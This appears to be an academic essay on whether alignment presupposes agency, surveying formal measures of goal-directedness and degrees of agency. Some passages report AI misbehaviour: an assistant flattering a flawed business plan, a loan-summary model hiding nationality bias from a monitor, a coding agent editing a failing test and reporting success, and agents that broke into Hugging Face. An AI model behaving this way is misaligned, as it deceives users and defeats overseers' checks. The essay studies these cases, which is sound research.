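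We can usually guess that an animal wants food, safety or mates, so when a mouse avoids one hole and runs toward another, we can infer where it thinks the cat is. With a language model, we are unsure of both its wants and its beliefs. Training minimizes a measure of error called the training loss. Smith and colleagues compare saying that the model wants to reduce this loss to saying that every animal wants to maximize its genetic fitness, which isn't something animals have in mind.

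Suppose an assistant tells a user that a badly flawed business plan is excellent. Different combinations of desire and belief predict this answer. The assistant may want to help and believe the plan is good, in which case it has made an honest mistake, like Christiano's assistant with the apples, and is still aligned on his definition. Or it may want to please the user and believe the plan is bad, in which case it is misaligned.

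We could next tell the assistant that a competitor wrote the plan and see whether its opinion of the plan drops. But a model's apparent beliefs depend on context much more than a person's do, and models readily play a part when given a description of a situation. If the assistant now criticizes the plan, it may be revealing what it believed all along, have formed a new belief, or be playing a tough investor.

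We often judge what people believe by comparing their words with their deeds. Someone who praises a plan but refuses to put money into it probably doesn't believe the praise. In a conversation, though, a language model can only produce more text. It may well contradict itself, and Smith and colleagues see no obvious way to decide which statement expresses its real belief.

Some of the uncertainty is about whether there is a goal at all. Smith and colleagues discuss a model that researchers trained to summarize loan applications for a second copy of the model, which made the decision. The researchers deliberately rewarded the system for favoring certain nationalities, while a monitor penalized any explicit mention of nationality in the summary. The model learned to describe applicants from the disfavored groups in more critical language, which the monitor didn't catch. It may have planned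 to hide what it was doing, or it may just have acquired a reflex for writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues guess that it was a reflex, because the training was so narrow, but they think it would take further investigation to tell.

They compare this with a dog that whines at the door as if it needed to go out, then plays in the garden. The dog may be trying to mislead its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The second explanation is more likely if the dog keeps whining the same way when its owner is clearly skeptical.

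AI agents with tools provide more evidence because they act as well as talk. A coding agent may report that its program works after changing the test that the program was failing. Its report then conflicts with its action, as when someone praises a plan but won't invest in it. Smith and colleagues still think a learned reflex is probably the best explanation for this behavior. Researchers could check by varying whether the agent has reason to think someone will inspect the test, which should affect its behavior if it is planning to deceive but not if it is acting on reflex.

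## Measuring whether a system is an agent

It is hard to tell a goal from a reflex just by watching a system, so several groups of researchers have tried to use a formula instead. They all start from Dennett's idea that we should attribute goals to a system when doing so helps us predict it, but their formulas give different results for a thermostat.

### Agent or device

*Agents and Devices* (Orseau, McGill and Legg, 2018) compares two hypotheses about a system. If it is a *device*, a rule maps its inputs directly to its outputs, such as "if the room is below 20 degrees, turn the heating on". If it is an *agent*, it chooses outputs that serve some goal, apart from occasional mistakes. Since the right rule or goal isn't known in advance, each hypothesis averages over many candidates, giving more weight to the more plausible ones.

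Let *x* be everything the system has observed and *y* everything it has done. $M_g(y \mid x)$ is the probability of those actions if the system is an agent, and $M_d(y \mid x)$ is their probability if it is a device. Orseau and colleagues treat the two hypotheses as equally likely at the start. Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a probability on new evidence, then gives

$$P(\text{agent} \mid x, y) = \frac{M_g(y \mid x)}{M_g(y \mid x) + M_d(y \mid x)}$$

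Here is an example with invented numbers. A system takes ten actions. The agent hypothesis gave each action a probability of 0.9, and the device hypothesis gave each 0.8. The probability of all ten is $0.9^{10} \approx 0.349$ on the agent hypothesis and $0.8^{10} \approx 0.107$ on the device hypothesis, a ratio of about 3.2 to 1. If the two hypotheses were equally likely at the start, the probability that the system is an agent is now 3.2/4.2, or about 0.76. After thirty actions at the same rates, it would be about 0.97.

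For a thermostat, "it wants the room at 20 degrees" and "it switches the heating on below 20 degrees" predict the same actions, so the ratio stays at 1 and the probability stays where it started, however long we watch. Orseau and colleagues place the thermostat on a "knife edge" because the two descriptions are about equally simple. In the most general version of their method, a description loses half its weight for every extra bit of length, so a device description three bits shorter than the agent description would be favored by 8 to 1. But the lengths depend on the programming language we write the descriptions in, and a small change of language could reverse a three-bit lead. The search engine that ranks pages by clicks has the same problem.

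Orseau and colleagues tried a simple version of the method on a triangle moving around a grid with walls and four colored balloons. They compared the hypothesis that the triangle was a device, reacting only to the square in front of it and its own last move, with the hypothesis that it was an agent heading for one of the balloons. When the triangle went straight to the magenta balloon, the method favored the agent hypothesis by more than 900 to 1. It also favored the agent hypothesis when the triangle took 66 steps to reach the blue balloon instead of the 36 it needed, because a simple reactive rule would have had trouble getting there at all. When the triangle ran in circles or followed the walls, the method strongly favored the device hypothesis.

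The results depend on which candidates the researchers include. An observer might say that the wall-following triangle wants to avoid walls, but all four goals in the experiment were balloons, so the calculation did not include this one. It also had no option to reject both hypotheses. When the triangle moved at random for 100 steps, both hypotheses predicted its moves badly, but the device hypothesis did slightly better and received a probability of 0.92.

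### An agency condition in the definition of goal misgeneralization

In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021), Langosco, Koch and colleagues use this comparison to define one kind of misalignment. They trained a neural network to play CoinRun, a video game in which the player dodges enemies and obstacles to reach a coin. During training, the coin was always at the right end of the level. When they moved the coin to random places, the network generally ignored it and ran skillfully to the end of the level.

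They call this *goal misgeneralization* and distinguish it from a failure of capability, in which the player gets stuck or dies. Their definition has two conditions. The system must earn a low reward in the new environment, and its behavior there must satisfy, on average,

$$p_{\text{agt}}(\tau) > p_{\text{dev}}(\tau)$$

where τ is the sequence of situations and actions, and the two sides are its probabilities on the agent and device hypotheses. A system that fails like a device hasn't misgeneralized a goal. This is an explicit agency condition, although it applies to only one kind of misalignment, and Langosco and colleagues don't claim that devices can't be misaligned in other ways.

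They make the distinction because a system that capably pursues the wrong goal can use its abilities to reach arbitrarily bad outcomes, whereas an incompetent one mainly causes accidents. The remedy may differ too. Placing the coin at a random spot in 2 percent of the training levels made the network much more likely to go for it, because simply going right no longer earned the full reward.

*CoinRun* (2023) defines goal misgeneralization in terms of a second reward, R′. The system behaves as if it were maximizing R′ in both the old and new environments, but this maximizes the intended reward only in the old ones. Without a restriction on R′, the definition covers every failure, because any behavior maximizes a reward that is always zero. The definition doesn't mention devices, but comparing the system with a device is one way to exclude such empty goals.

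CoinRun may be a borderline case. The description "run right and jump over whatever is in the way" treats the network as a device, and it may predict the network's moves about as well as "it wants to reach the right-hand end". Langosco and colleagues calculated the two probabilities only for a simpler grid world. For CoinRun, they argue that a plausible goal explains what the network does. Their maze experiment offers better evidence of a goal. They trained a network to find cheese that was always in the upper right corner of a maze, and when they moved the cheese, the network still went to the corner. The route differed from maze to maze, so no fixed sequence of moves would have worked.

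### Whether the system would change its policy

A comparison based only on what a system does can make a lucky fit look like a goal. In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) give the example of a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be no different if the pipe were wider. The example does little damage to Orseau and colleagues' approach, since "it stays where it is" is a short device description of a rock. Kenton and colleagues propose that agents are systems that would change their policy if their actions had different effects.

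They illustrate the test with a mouse in the middle of three squares. The mouse chooses left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it meant to go only 75 percent of the time. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and on the left otherwise. If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.7, compared with 0.3 if it chooses left. If an experimenter then changes the probability that the cheese is on the right to 0.1 and gives the mouse enough trials to find out, the chances are reversed, and a mouse that wants cheese will start choosing left.

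In symbols, let $\tilde{D}$ be the mouse's rule for choosing and $\tilde{U}$ the way its position determines whether it gets cheese. The notation *do* means that the experimenter sets something deliberately. The mouse passes the first part of the test if, with everything else fixed, there are settings *u* and *u*′ such that

$$P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{U} = u)) \neq P(\tilde{D} \mid do(\tilde{U} = u'))$$

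The experimenter must then check that the difference disappears when the mouse's choice no longer affects where it goes. If the mouse still switched sides, it would be responding to the change for some reason other than its consequences.

A thermostat fails this test. If someone replaces the heater with a cooler, the thermostat will still turn the cooler on whenever the room is cold. But its designers would have built it differently if they had known about the cooler, so Kenton and colleagues count the thermostat *together with the process that created it* as an agent. They think this shows that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whoever or whatever made them. *Agentic AI Needs a Systems Theory* (Miehling, Ramamurthy and colleagues, 2025) bases its definition on theirs but excludes the thermostat because it can't adapt.

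Kenton and colleagues treat most trained game-playing networks the same way. A network's policy is frozen after training, so in general only the network and its training process together make an agent. If their test is used as the agency condition, the CoinRun network, a standard example of a system that learned the wrong goal, probably isn't an agent by itself and so would be neither aligned nor misaligned. The training process rewarded the network for reaching the coin, as the researchers wanted, and the wrong goal appeared in the network it produced. This counts against the reply that the misaligned agent is the network and its training process together.

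The test is more helpful for a certain kind of recommender system. To remove recommenders' incentive to change users' opinions, some researchers had proposed training them to maximize clicks predicted by a model of the user instead of actual clicks. Kenton and colleagues point out that developers often build such a model from past clicks. If people's opinions started to respond differently to recommendations, their clicks would change, which would change the model and then what the system learned to recommend. The system, including its training, therefore adapts to how people can be influenced. Kenton and colleagues take this as a sign that it influences them in a goal-directed way.

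### Maximum entropy goal-directedness

*Measuring Goal-Directedness* (MacDermott, Fox and colleagues, 2024), which shares two authors with *Discovering Agents*, introduces a measure that gives a score instead of a yes or no. The measure, called *maximum entropy goal-directedness* (MEG), is how much better we can predict a system's choices by supposing that it pursues a particular goal than by guessing at random.

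To calculate it, we first need to know what the goal predicts. Let *U* be a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome according to how well it serves the goal. A perfect agent would always take the best action, but real agents make mistakes, so MacDermott and colleagues consider every level of competence. For each level, they use the most random policy that achieves it, so as to assume nothing about the system except the goal and how well it does. For a single decision, this policy has the form

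$$\pi_\beta(d \mid s) \propto \exp(\beta \cdot \mathbb{E}[U \mid d, s])$$

where *s* is what the system observes, *d* is an action, and β is its competence. At β = 0, the choice is completely random, and as β grows, the best action becomes more and more likely. The score of a system with actual policy π and *n* possible actions is

$$\text{MEG}_U(\pi) = \max_\beta \; \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\log \pi_\beta(D \mid S) - \log \tfrac{1}{n}\right]$$

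We choose the level of competence that best fits the system's actual choices, average the log probability of those choices at that level, and subtract the average for random guessing. If there are several decisions, we add up the results.

Suppose a mouse can see whether the cheese is on its left or right and goes toward it 80 percent of the time. The best-fitting policy also goes toward the cheese 80 percent of the time, and it assigns the mouse's choices an average log probability of −0.50. Random guessing gives −0.69, so the mouse scores the difference, 0.19. A mouse that always goes toward the cheese scores 0.69, the highest possible score for one choice between two options.

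MacDermott and colleagues prove that nothing is goal-directed toward an outcome it can't affect. If a system's actions make no difference to *U*, every policy achieves the same expected utility. The most random policy that achieves it chooses completely at random, and this predicts the system's actions no better than guessing, so the score is 0. A stone scores 0 for every goal, and a weather forecast scores 0 for the goal of making it rain, provided nobody's response to the forecast changes the weather.

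A mouse that always runs away from the cheese also scores 0.69. This makes sense for testing whether its behavior is about cheese at all, but an alignment verdict depends on whether the mouse seeks or avoids the cheese. MacDermott and colleagues mention that one could make the score negative when a system does worse than chance.

Thermostats score highly on MEG because it compares a goal's predictions with random guessing rather than with the predictions of a mechanical rule. If exactly one of a thermostat's two actions is best for keeping the room at 20 degrees, and the thermostat always takes it, it scores 0.69 per decision, the same as the perfect mouse. A defender of the agency condition who used MEG would therefore have to count the thermostat as aligned or add another requirement. The table compares the three approaches on this and two other systems. Some entries apply the definitions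 to cases their inventors didn't discuss.

| System | Orseau and colleagues | Kenton and colleagues | MEG |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stone | Device | Not an agent | 0 for any goal |
| Working thermostat | Depends on the prior | Not an agent without its designers | Maximum, for keeping the room at the set temperature |
| Trained CoinRun network | Agent, if "reach the right-hand end" predicts better than a reactive rule | Probably not an agent without its training process | High for reaching the right-hand end, low for reaching a coin placed elsewhere |

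MEG also depends on which outcomes we look at. Any system that always does the same thing in the same situation gets the maximum score for the goal of performing exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues therefore think that measuring a language model's goal-directedness toward the text it produces would tell us little. A low score doesn't prove that a system has no goals, because researchers may not have measured the outcome it was pursuing. Researchers also need to try out different policies in the system's environment, which is easy in a small grid and much harder for an agent that sends email to real people.

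### Whether agency depends on a frame of reference

Abel, Barreto and colleagues (2025), in *Agency Is Frame-Dependent*, argue that disagreements like the one about the thermostat are unavoidable. They adopt four conditions for agency from earlier work: an agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal, and adapts its behavior to pursue that goal. They argue that checking each condition first requires a choice that the system itself doesn't settle, and they call the four choices together a *reference frame*.

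We could draw a thermostat's boundary around the box on the wall or include the boiler. Whether the thermostat is the source of its actions depends on which variables we put in our causal model, and Kenton and colleagues acknowledge that their own method depends on this choice. Even a broken thermostat that always sets the room to 20 degrees could have that as its goal, so we need a principle for deciding which goals are meaningful. A working thermostat adapts if any change in its output counts as adapting, but not if it has to change the rule it follows.

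If Abel and colleagues are right, "The thermostat is neither aligned nor misaligned" is incomplete, much like "The train is moving at 50 miles an hour" until someone says relative to what. One person could call the thermostat aligned and another could call it neither, and both could be right in their own frames. The agency condition could still be true, but anyone who judged a system to be neither would have to specify a frame. The case for accusing someone of a category error for calling a thermostat aligned would also be weaker, because they might just be using a different, equally reasonable frame.

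Abel and colleagues present their argument as philosophical and don't offer a formal proof. One reply is that a thermostat and a thermostat plus its designers have different boundaries and so are different things, which makes it unsurprising that one is an agent and the other isn't. Abel and colleagues anticipate this reply and answer that their case doesn't rest on boundaries alone, since the other three conditions also depend on a frame.

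Abel and colleagues also describe the choice of frame as arbitrary, which seems too strong for goals. In one of their examples, a rock has the goal of convincing everyone that it is a rock. We can reject that goal because it doesn't help us predict anything, which is also why Dennett rejected the lectern's. They themselves suggest that predictive power might be a good principle for choosing frames, though they leave open which principles are defensible.

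Their point about adaptation is harder to answer. It explains why the thermostat gets the top score on MEG but fails Kenton's test. The thermostat scores well on MEG because it responds correctly to the temperature, but Kenton and colleagues require a response to changes in what the heater does. Both are reasonable meanings of "adapt". People who want to know what a system will do when its circumstances change have a reason to prefer Kenton's sense, but that reason depends on their purposes rather than on anything about the thermostat.

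### The cheese-craving stone

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) conclude in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. In their view, a score like MEG describes how well a system fits a particular formal model, not a property of the system itself.

Rajcic and Søgaard give an example in which a stone replaces the mouse. The stone can't move, so nothing else it could do would be better for getting the cheese. Its behavior is therefore optimal, and if optimal behavior shows a goal, the stone has the goal of getting the cheese. They concede that the result about outcomes a system can't affect may already cover this case, and it does, because the stone scores 0.

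They then replace the cheese with a black hole that swallows the mouse whichever way it goes. The mouse does move, and they think whether it counts as goal-directed toward the black hole depends on how we set up the model. But if every choice leads to the same result, every policy has the same expected utility, so the mouse scores 0 by the same proof as the stone. A mouse that wanted to reach the black hole would also score 0, which is acceptable if 0 means only that its behavior provides no evidence of the goal.

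Their problem about how finely to specify a goal is more serious. Does the mouse want cheese, this piece of cheese, or just something to eat? Would it want the cheese if it could only eat it tomorrow? If all the cheese in an experiment is cheddar, "it wants cheese" and "it wants cheddar" predict the same behavior. An experimenter can add some brie, but the experiment will always leave other distinctions untested.

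One of MacDermott and colleagues' own experiments shows that this can affect the results. They calculated the best policy for crossing a grid beside a cliff to a goal region, which they varied from one to four squares long. As the region grew, the score for the actual goal fell from 37.8 to 18.9, because an easier goal provides less evidence that anything is pursuing it. But when they had the method search for the best-fitting goal, the score stayed between about 32 and 35. The policy always headed for the nearest goal squares, so a goal consisting of only those squares predicted its route better. The best-fitting goal was therefore narrower than the one the policy was designed to achieve.

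This matters more for choosing between "aligned" and "misaligned" than for deciding whether either word applies. During training, "reach the coin" and "reach the right-hand end" fit the CoinRun network equally well. Either way the network has a goal, so someone who accepts the agency condition can say that one of the two words applies, but its developers wanted only the first goal. Moving the coin settled which goal fit better. Langosco and colleagues then tested "move right" against "move toward a wall", and the results favored "move right". Researchers can't test every distinction, but they can make progress by testing the ones that matter to them.

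Rajcic and Søgaard also doubt that looking inside a system would settle the matter. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, then trained another program to tell from a network's internal numbers which task it had learned. The program did no better than chance. They infer that networks can achieve the same goal in so many ways that the goal leaves no recognizable trace. Tiny networks that only sorted points into two groups are weak evidence for such a broad claim, and a program that examined a network's activity as it worked might get a different result.

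If Rajcic and Søgaard are right, goal-based definitions of alignment have a serious problem. Calling a system misaligned in Christiano's sense would mean that a particular model of it as having goals fits well and that those goals are bad. Someone with a different model could disagree, and no measurement of the system would show who was right. Calling a system neither aligned nor misaligned would have the same weakness, since it would mean only that no model with goals fits well. Behavior-based definitions would be less affected. Rajcic and Søgaard recommend putting AI systems in realistic simulations and watching what they do, which doesn't require deciding what the systems want. They don't object to measures of goal-directedness as practical tools, as long as researchers state the assumptions behind them and use them only where those assumptions are appropriate.

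## Agency by degrees

A measure like MEG can give a system a low, nonzero score, but none of the labels "aligned", "misaligned" and "neither" obviously fits a system that is only slightly an agent. If agency comes in degrees, defenders of the agency condition must either say how much of it a system needs before it can be aligned or misaligned, or let the verdicts come in degrees too.

### Profiles of agency

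Many recent accounts divide agency into several dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel (2025), in *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance*, use four, each with levels from 0 to 5. *Autonomy* is how far a system can act without outside direction. *Efficacy* combines how much it can change its surroundings with how much those surroundings matter, so a system with small effects on the physical world gets the same 3 as one with nearly full control of a simulation. *Goal complexity* starts at no goal, rises through a single goal pursued directly, and reaches goals that the system breaks into many subgoals or even sets for itself. *Generality* is the range of tasks it can do. They score four systems:

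| System | Autonomy | Efficacy | Goal complexity | Generality |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaGo | 3 | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| ChatGPT-3.5, chat only | 2 | 2 | 3 | 3 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet with tools | 3 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| Waymo self-driving car | 4 | 4 | 4 | 2 |

Kasirzadeh and Gabriel hold that something with no goal isn't an agent. This minimum is low enough that a thermostat arguably meets it, since level 1 requires only a single goal pursued fairly directly.

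*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Dias Ferreira, 2026) sets a higher minimum for agency. An agent must have lasting commitments, perceive its situation, weigh how much the situation matters, choose among permitted behaviors, and revise what it does based on the results. A system that lacks any of these five isn't an agent, however capable it is. Above that minimum, agency is a matter of degree. Dias Ferreira scores each element as absent (0), partial (½) or full (1), does the same for four further features, such as whether the system can decide for itself when to act, and averages the nine scores. A thermostat gets 22 percent, a chatbot without memory 33, a chat assistant with memory and tools 39, and a coding agent 56. The thermostat and the chatbot fall below the minimum because they don't weigh how much anything matters based on what they have stored. These scores are one theorist's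 judgments, and the paper reports no experiments.

Philosophers have proposed both profiles of agency and strict minimums for it. Dung (2025), in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, argues for a profile with five dimensions: goal-directedness, autonomy, direct impact on the world, long-term planning, and acting for reasons. Three of these also appear in *Harms from Increasingly Agentic Algorithmic Systems* (2023), which adds how well a system can reach a goal without being told how. Acting for reasons is the most demanding of Dung's dimensions. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel avoid anything like it by not requiring humanlike mental states.

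In 2009, Xabier Barandiaran and colleagues proposed a minimum standard for agency that most software fails to meet. Fourie (2026), in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems*, summarizes its three conditions. An agent must create its own boundary instead of having an observer draw one, act by norms set by its own conditions of existence, and actively regulate its interactions with its surroundings. A bacterium swimming toward sugar is an example, because it maintains its own membrane and will die without food. Barandiaran and a coauthor later concluded that current language models are not agents.

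These conditions may be right for biology, but they are a poor basis for the agency condition. Miehling and colleagues distinguish autonomy about means (finding one's own way to a given goal) from autonomy about ends (having goals of one's own). The agents that broke into Hugging Face needed only the first kind to do something their developers hadn't intended. If "misaligned" required a system to set its own norms of survival, the word wouldn't apply to those agents.

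### Why there may be no single order

Claude with tools scores at least as high as ChatGPT-3.5 on all four of Kasirzadeh and Gabriel's dimensions, so it is more of an agent no matter how we weight them. But Waymo's car has more autonomy and efficacy than Claude, and less generality. The car scores higher, 14 to 13, if we add the levels, but Claude scores higher, 19 to 18, if we count generality three times. Adding levels also assumes that every step is worth the same, which the definitions of the levels don't support.

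The choice of dimensions matters as much as the weights. Miehling and colleagues grade systems on how they generate actions, model the results, and adapt. Their five examples happen to form a single order on these scales, from lowest to highest: thermostat, language model, self-driving car, robotic gripper, human. The gripper outranks the language model partly because it updates its grasping policy after failures, while the model adjusts only to the context it is given. On a scale of generality, the gripper would rank far below the model.

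*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) distinguishes agency from autonomy, treating changing the environment with tools as a matter of agency and asking for approval as a matter of autonomy. An agent that can do more than another but has to ask first may therefore have more agency and less autonomy. *Active Inference* (2026) also objects to linear levels of autonomy, because autonomy itself has several dimensions.

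A defender of the agency condition could reply that only goal-directedness matters here, because the condition is about goals. AlphaGo can affect nothing except a game of Go, but its goal is still clear. This is a good reply, and it means efficacy and generality can be set aside. But the defender still needs a measure of goal-directedness, and MEG gives a working thermostat the highest possible score.

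### Three meanings of "somewhat aligned"

Suppose we had such a measure, running from 0 to 1, and someone called a travel-booking assistant "somewhat aligned". They could mean any of three things.

- **The goals match closely but imperfectly.** The assistant clearly pursues cheap and convenient trips, as its user wants, but cares slightly too much about price.
- **The goals match, but the assistant is only partly an agent.** It tends to favor convenient trips, but the tendency is weak and disappears when the user rewords the request. Whatever goal it has is the right one.
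- **The speaker is unsure.** They have read a few conversations and can't tell whether the assistant has goals, or whether those goals are the right ones.

The developers should respond differently in each case. An assistant that overvalues price needs a different goal. One with a weak tendency toward the right goal may need no correction, though it would be more fully aligned if it were more persistent. If the speaker is merely unsure, the developers need more tests.

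"70 percent aligned" could describe all three. Orseau and colleagues calculate a probability, which fits the last meaning. A 0.7 probability that a system is an agent doesn't make it seven tenths of an agent, just as a 0.7 probability that a woman is pregnant doesn't make her seven tenths pregnant.

### A cut-off

The simplest way to keep all-or-nothing verdicts is to choose a cut-off for agency. A system below it is neither aligned nor misaligned, and a system above it is fully one or the other, even if it only just passes.

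The obvious objection is that the line will be arbitrary. Dias Ferreira's chatbot and chat assistant differ in only one of the nine scores, by half a point. Yet if whatever goals they have conflict with what users want, the assistant is misaligned while the chatbot is neither aligned nor misaligned. Dias Ferreira recognizes that such placements are sensitive and recommends reporting the alternative when a required element is close to the boundary.

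Many useful words have arbitrary cut-offs, however. In many countries a person becomes an adult at 18, though little about them changes overnight. The law needs a cut-off, and an imperfect one that everyone knows is better than none. A regulator deciding which systems need an alignment audit could reasonably choose one for the same reason.

But this reply only defends a convention, which is not enough to support the category-error argument. A person who calls a 17-year-old an adult may be wrong about the law, but they haven't applied the word to the wrong kind of thing. Similarly, someone who calls the chatbot misaligned may only be using a lower cut-off for agency. A defender could avoid an arbitrary cut-off by excluding only things that have no goal at all. The agency condition would then exclude stones, which few people were arguing about, but perhaps not thermostats.

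A cut-off can also be a checklist of required elements. Dias Ferreira gives 61 percent to a line of research on software that weighs the benefit of acting against the disruption to its user. A system built only from that research would lack one of the five required elements, so it wouldn't be an agent, even though the coding agent, at 56 percent, is one. Anyone who uses a checklist like this has to defend each item on it, and whether a system can count as "misaligned" then depends on features that may have little to do with goals.

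### A verdict only as strong as the agency

Another option is to let the verdict inherit its strength from the agency. A standard way to calculate with degrees of truth is to give "P and Q" the lower of the two degrees and to give "not P" one minus the degree of P. Let *a* be how much of an agent the system is and *m* how well its goals match what people want. If "aligned" means "an agent whose goals match", then

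$$\text{aligned} = \min(a, m), \quad \text{misaligned} = \min(a, 1 - m), \quad \text{neither} = 1 - a$$

Here "neither" means "not an agent". A system with agency 0.3 and match 0.9 is aligned to degree 0.3, misaligned to degree 0.1 and neither to degree 0.7. The table adds three more invented systems.

| Agency | Match | Aligned | Misaligned | Neither |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
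| 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| 0.9 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.7 | 0.1 |

The rule rightly stops us from making much of the "alignment" of a system that hardly pursues anything. But under the rule all four systems are aligned to degree 0.3, although the goals fit almost perfectly in one case and badly in another. The middle two rows have the same three numbers, so a reader can't use them to tell a fairly good match from a poor one.

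The numbers also probably don't mean anything. The first row adds up to 1.1, so they aren't probabilities. Multiplying instead of taking the lower number gives 0.27, 0.03 and 0.7, which add up to 1. These make sense if 0.3 is the probability that the system is an agent and 0.9 is the probability that its goals match if it is one. But then they measure the speaker's uncertainty, and the system may be fully an agent or not one at all.

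Taking the lower number also assumes that agency and match share a scale. Suppose one researcher scores a system 0.8 for agency and 0.7 for match, so the system is aligned to degree 0.7, limited by its goals. A second researcher could square every agency score without changing how systems rank in agency, but this system would then score 0.64 for agency, and its lack of agency would become the limit. Unless there is a reason to prefer one scale, there is no fact about which of the two limits the system's alignment.

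Dias Ferreira proposes a formula with a similar structure, which in simpler notation is:

$$\text{alignment score} = C\,e^{-\beta V}$$

*C* is a capability score for how fully the system has the features that its form of agency requires. *V* adds up the severity of its rule violations, each graded from 0 to 1, and β sets how strictly to count them. If β is 1, a system with a capability score of 0.5 that never breaks a rule gets 0.5, while one with a capability score of 0.9 and violations adding up to 0.5 gets 0.9 × 0.61, or about 0.55. The second system scores as more aligned, despite breaking rules, because it is more of an agent. Crossing a limit marked as inviolable reduces the score to zero, which prevents the worst results but not this one. It is better to evaluate capability, violations and fit with the user's mandate separately, as Dias Ferreira also recommends, than to use the formula.

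### Reporting agency and match separately

Following that advice, a tester would report only "agency 0.3, match 0.9", or give a profile in place of the 0.3. This keeps the four systems in the table distinct. Readers who want a verdict can apply their own cut-off, and two people who disagree about whether to call the system aligned may still agree on both numbers.

Reporting a system's degree of agency alongside its alignment also helps readers judge how much evidence the alignment claim needs. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel point out that people can check a system with simple goals by comparing its outputs with its instructions, as when they compare a program's summaries with human ones. This becomes much harder when a system plans far ahead or balances several aims. A match of 0.9 on a few dozen test questions might be convincing for a summarizer but nearly worthless for an agent that runs a company's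 purchasing.

The two halves of the report aren't fully independent, though. If a system has no goals, there is nothing to match, and the tester has to leave the second half blank. This is equivalent to the old verdict of "neither", but it now applies only at the bottom of the scale. Just above the bottom, the system's behavior provides so little evidence of any goal that a precise figure for the match would be misleading. Somebody still has to decide whether to release the system, and a one-word verdict would not obviously lead to a better decision than a two-part report.

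### Supervaluation and degrees of truth

People will keep using "aligned" and "misaligned" without specifying degrees, which raises the question of what they can truly say about a borderline agent. One approach is to give sentences degrees of truth. Under the main alternative, *supervaluation*, a sentence is true if it is true on every reasonable way of making its vague words precise, false if it is false on every one, and otherwise neither true nor false (a truth-value gap).

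Suppose reasonable cut-offs for agency run from 0.2 to 0.6, and an assistant has agency 0.3 and goals that match by any reasonable standard. "It is aligned" is true with a cut-off of 0.25 and false with one of 0.5, so the sentence has no truth value. At every cut-off, "It is misaligned" is false and "Either it is aligned or it isn't an agent" is true, so the first is false and the second is true.

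Degrees of truth work badly for that last sentence. An "or" sentence gets the higher of its parts' degrees. Here those are 0.3 and 0.7, so the sentence is true only to degree 0.7, although no reasonable cut-off makes it false. "Neither" has a similar problem if we read it as "not aligned and not misaligned" instead of "not an agent". A full agent whose goals match to degree 0.5 is then "neither" to degree 0.5, even though it certainly has goals.

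Supervaluation has drawbacks too. It gives the same status to an assistant at 0.21 and another at 0.59, although one is much closer to being a clear case. It also makes "There is an exact point at which agency begins" true, because every way of making the word precise has such a point, even though no particular point is the right one. These drawbacks seem less serious for alignment verdicts, since the approach identifies which statements hold wherever the cut-off is placed. It also suits profiles with several dimensions. "Claude with tools is more of an agent than ChatGPT-3.5" is true on every reasonable weighting, while "The Waymo car is more of an agent than Claude" is true on some weightings and false on others.

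### From base model to long-running agent

The last three test cases are often versions of the same model. Kasirzadeh and Gabriel note that a model's profile can vary enormously with its tools and surroundings, and that memory and reasoning can raise it further. Their scores for ChatGPT-3.5 and Claude 3.5 show the move from chatting to using tools, although current long-running agents work with less supervision than either. They don't score a base model, which is probably the least autonomous of the three but may be as general as the assistant, since it will continue almost any text.

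Suppose, with invented numbers, that agency rises from 0.1 in the base model to 0.3 in the chat assistant and 0.8 in the long-running agent, while the match stays at 0.7 because each version leans slightly too far toward pleasing people. If the cut-off for agency is 0.5, only the long-running agent counts as aligned or misaligned, although its goals fit no better or worse than those of the earlier versions. On the inheritance rule, the degree of alignment rises from 0.1 to 0.3 to 0.7. A developer could present this as steady progress on alignment when only the system's ability to pursue a slightly wrong goal has improved.

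Separate reports would show agency rising while the match stayed the same. In practice, testers couldn't assume the match had stayed the same, so they would have to measure it again at each increase in agency. In an assistant, a tendency to please might lead to nothing worse than praise for a weak business plan. If the system had a command line and a failing test, the same tendency could lead it to change the test and report success.

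## Malfunction and misalignment

Defenders of the agency condition can still criticize a bad search engine by saying that it malfunctions. On this proposal, only agents are aligned or misaligned, while other artifacts, such as thermostats, work or malfunction. The proposal also explains why people are tempted to call a search engine misaligned, since they have noticed a real failure but chosen the wrong word for it.

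A malfunction is an artifact's failure to do what it is for, so the proposal needs an account of what artifacts are for, including systems whose behavior nobody designed. The developers of a neural network choose its structure, its training data and a way of scoring its results, but what it does depends on how training adjusts the numbers inside it.

### What a thing is for

A heart pumps blood and also makes a thumping noise, but only the pumping is its function. In 1973 the philosopher Larry Wright argued that this is because the pumping explains why hearts are there and the noise doesn't. Ruth Millikan developed this idea into what is now called the *selected effects* theory. On this theory, a thing's function is whatever earlier things of its kind did that led to more of them. *Making AI Intelligible* (2024) gives the example of whiskers, which spread because cats that had them reproduced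 more. The theory allows for malfunction, because a diseased heart still has the history that makes pumping its function. Millikan thought any theory of function must allow for it, since the members of a functional category can "always be defective".

The theory has trouble with things with no history. Donald Davidson imagined lightning striking a swamp and assembling, by chance, an exact duplicate of a man. The duplicate's heart pumps, but the duplicate has no ancestors, so on this theory the heart isn't for pumping and couldn't malfunction by stopping. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) favors a looser version by Nicholas Shea, in which learning and design can also give things functions. That version suits neural networks better, because they have a training history but no ancestors.

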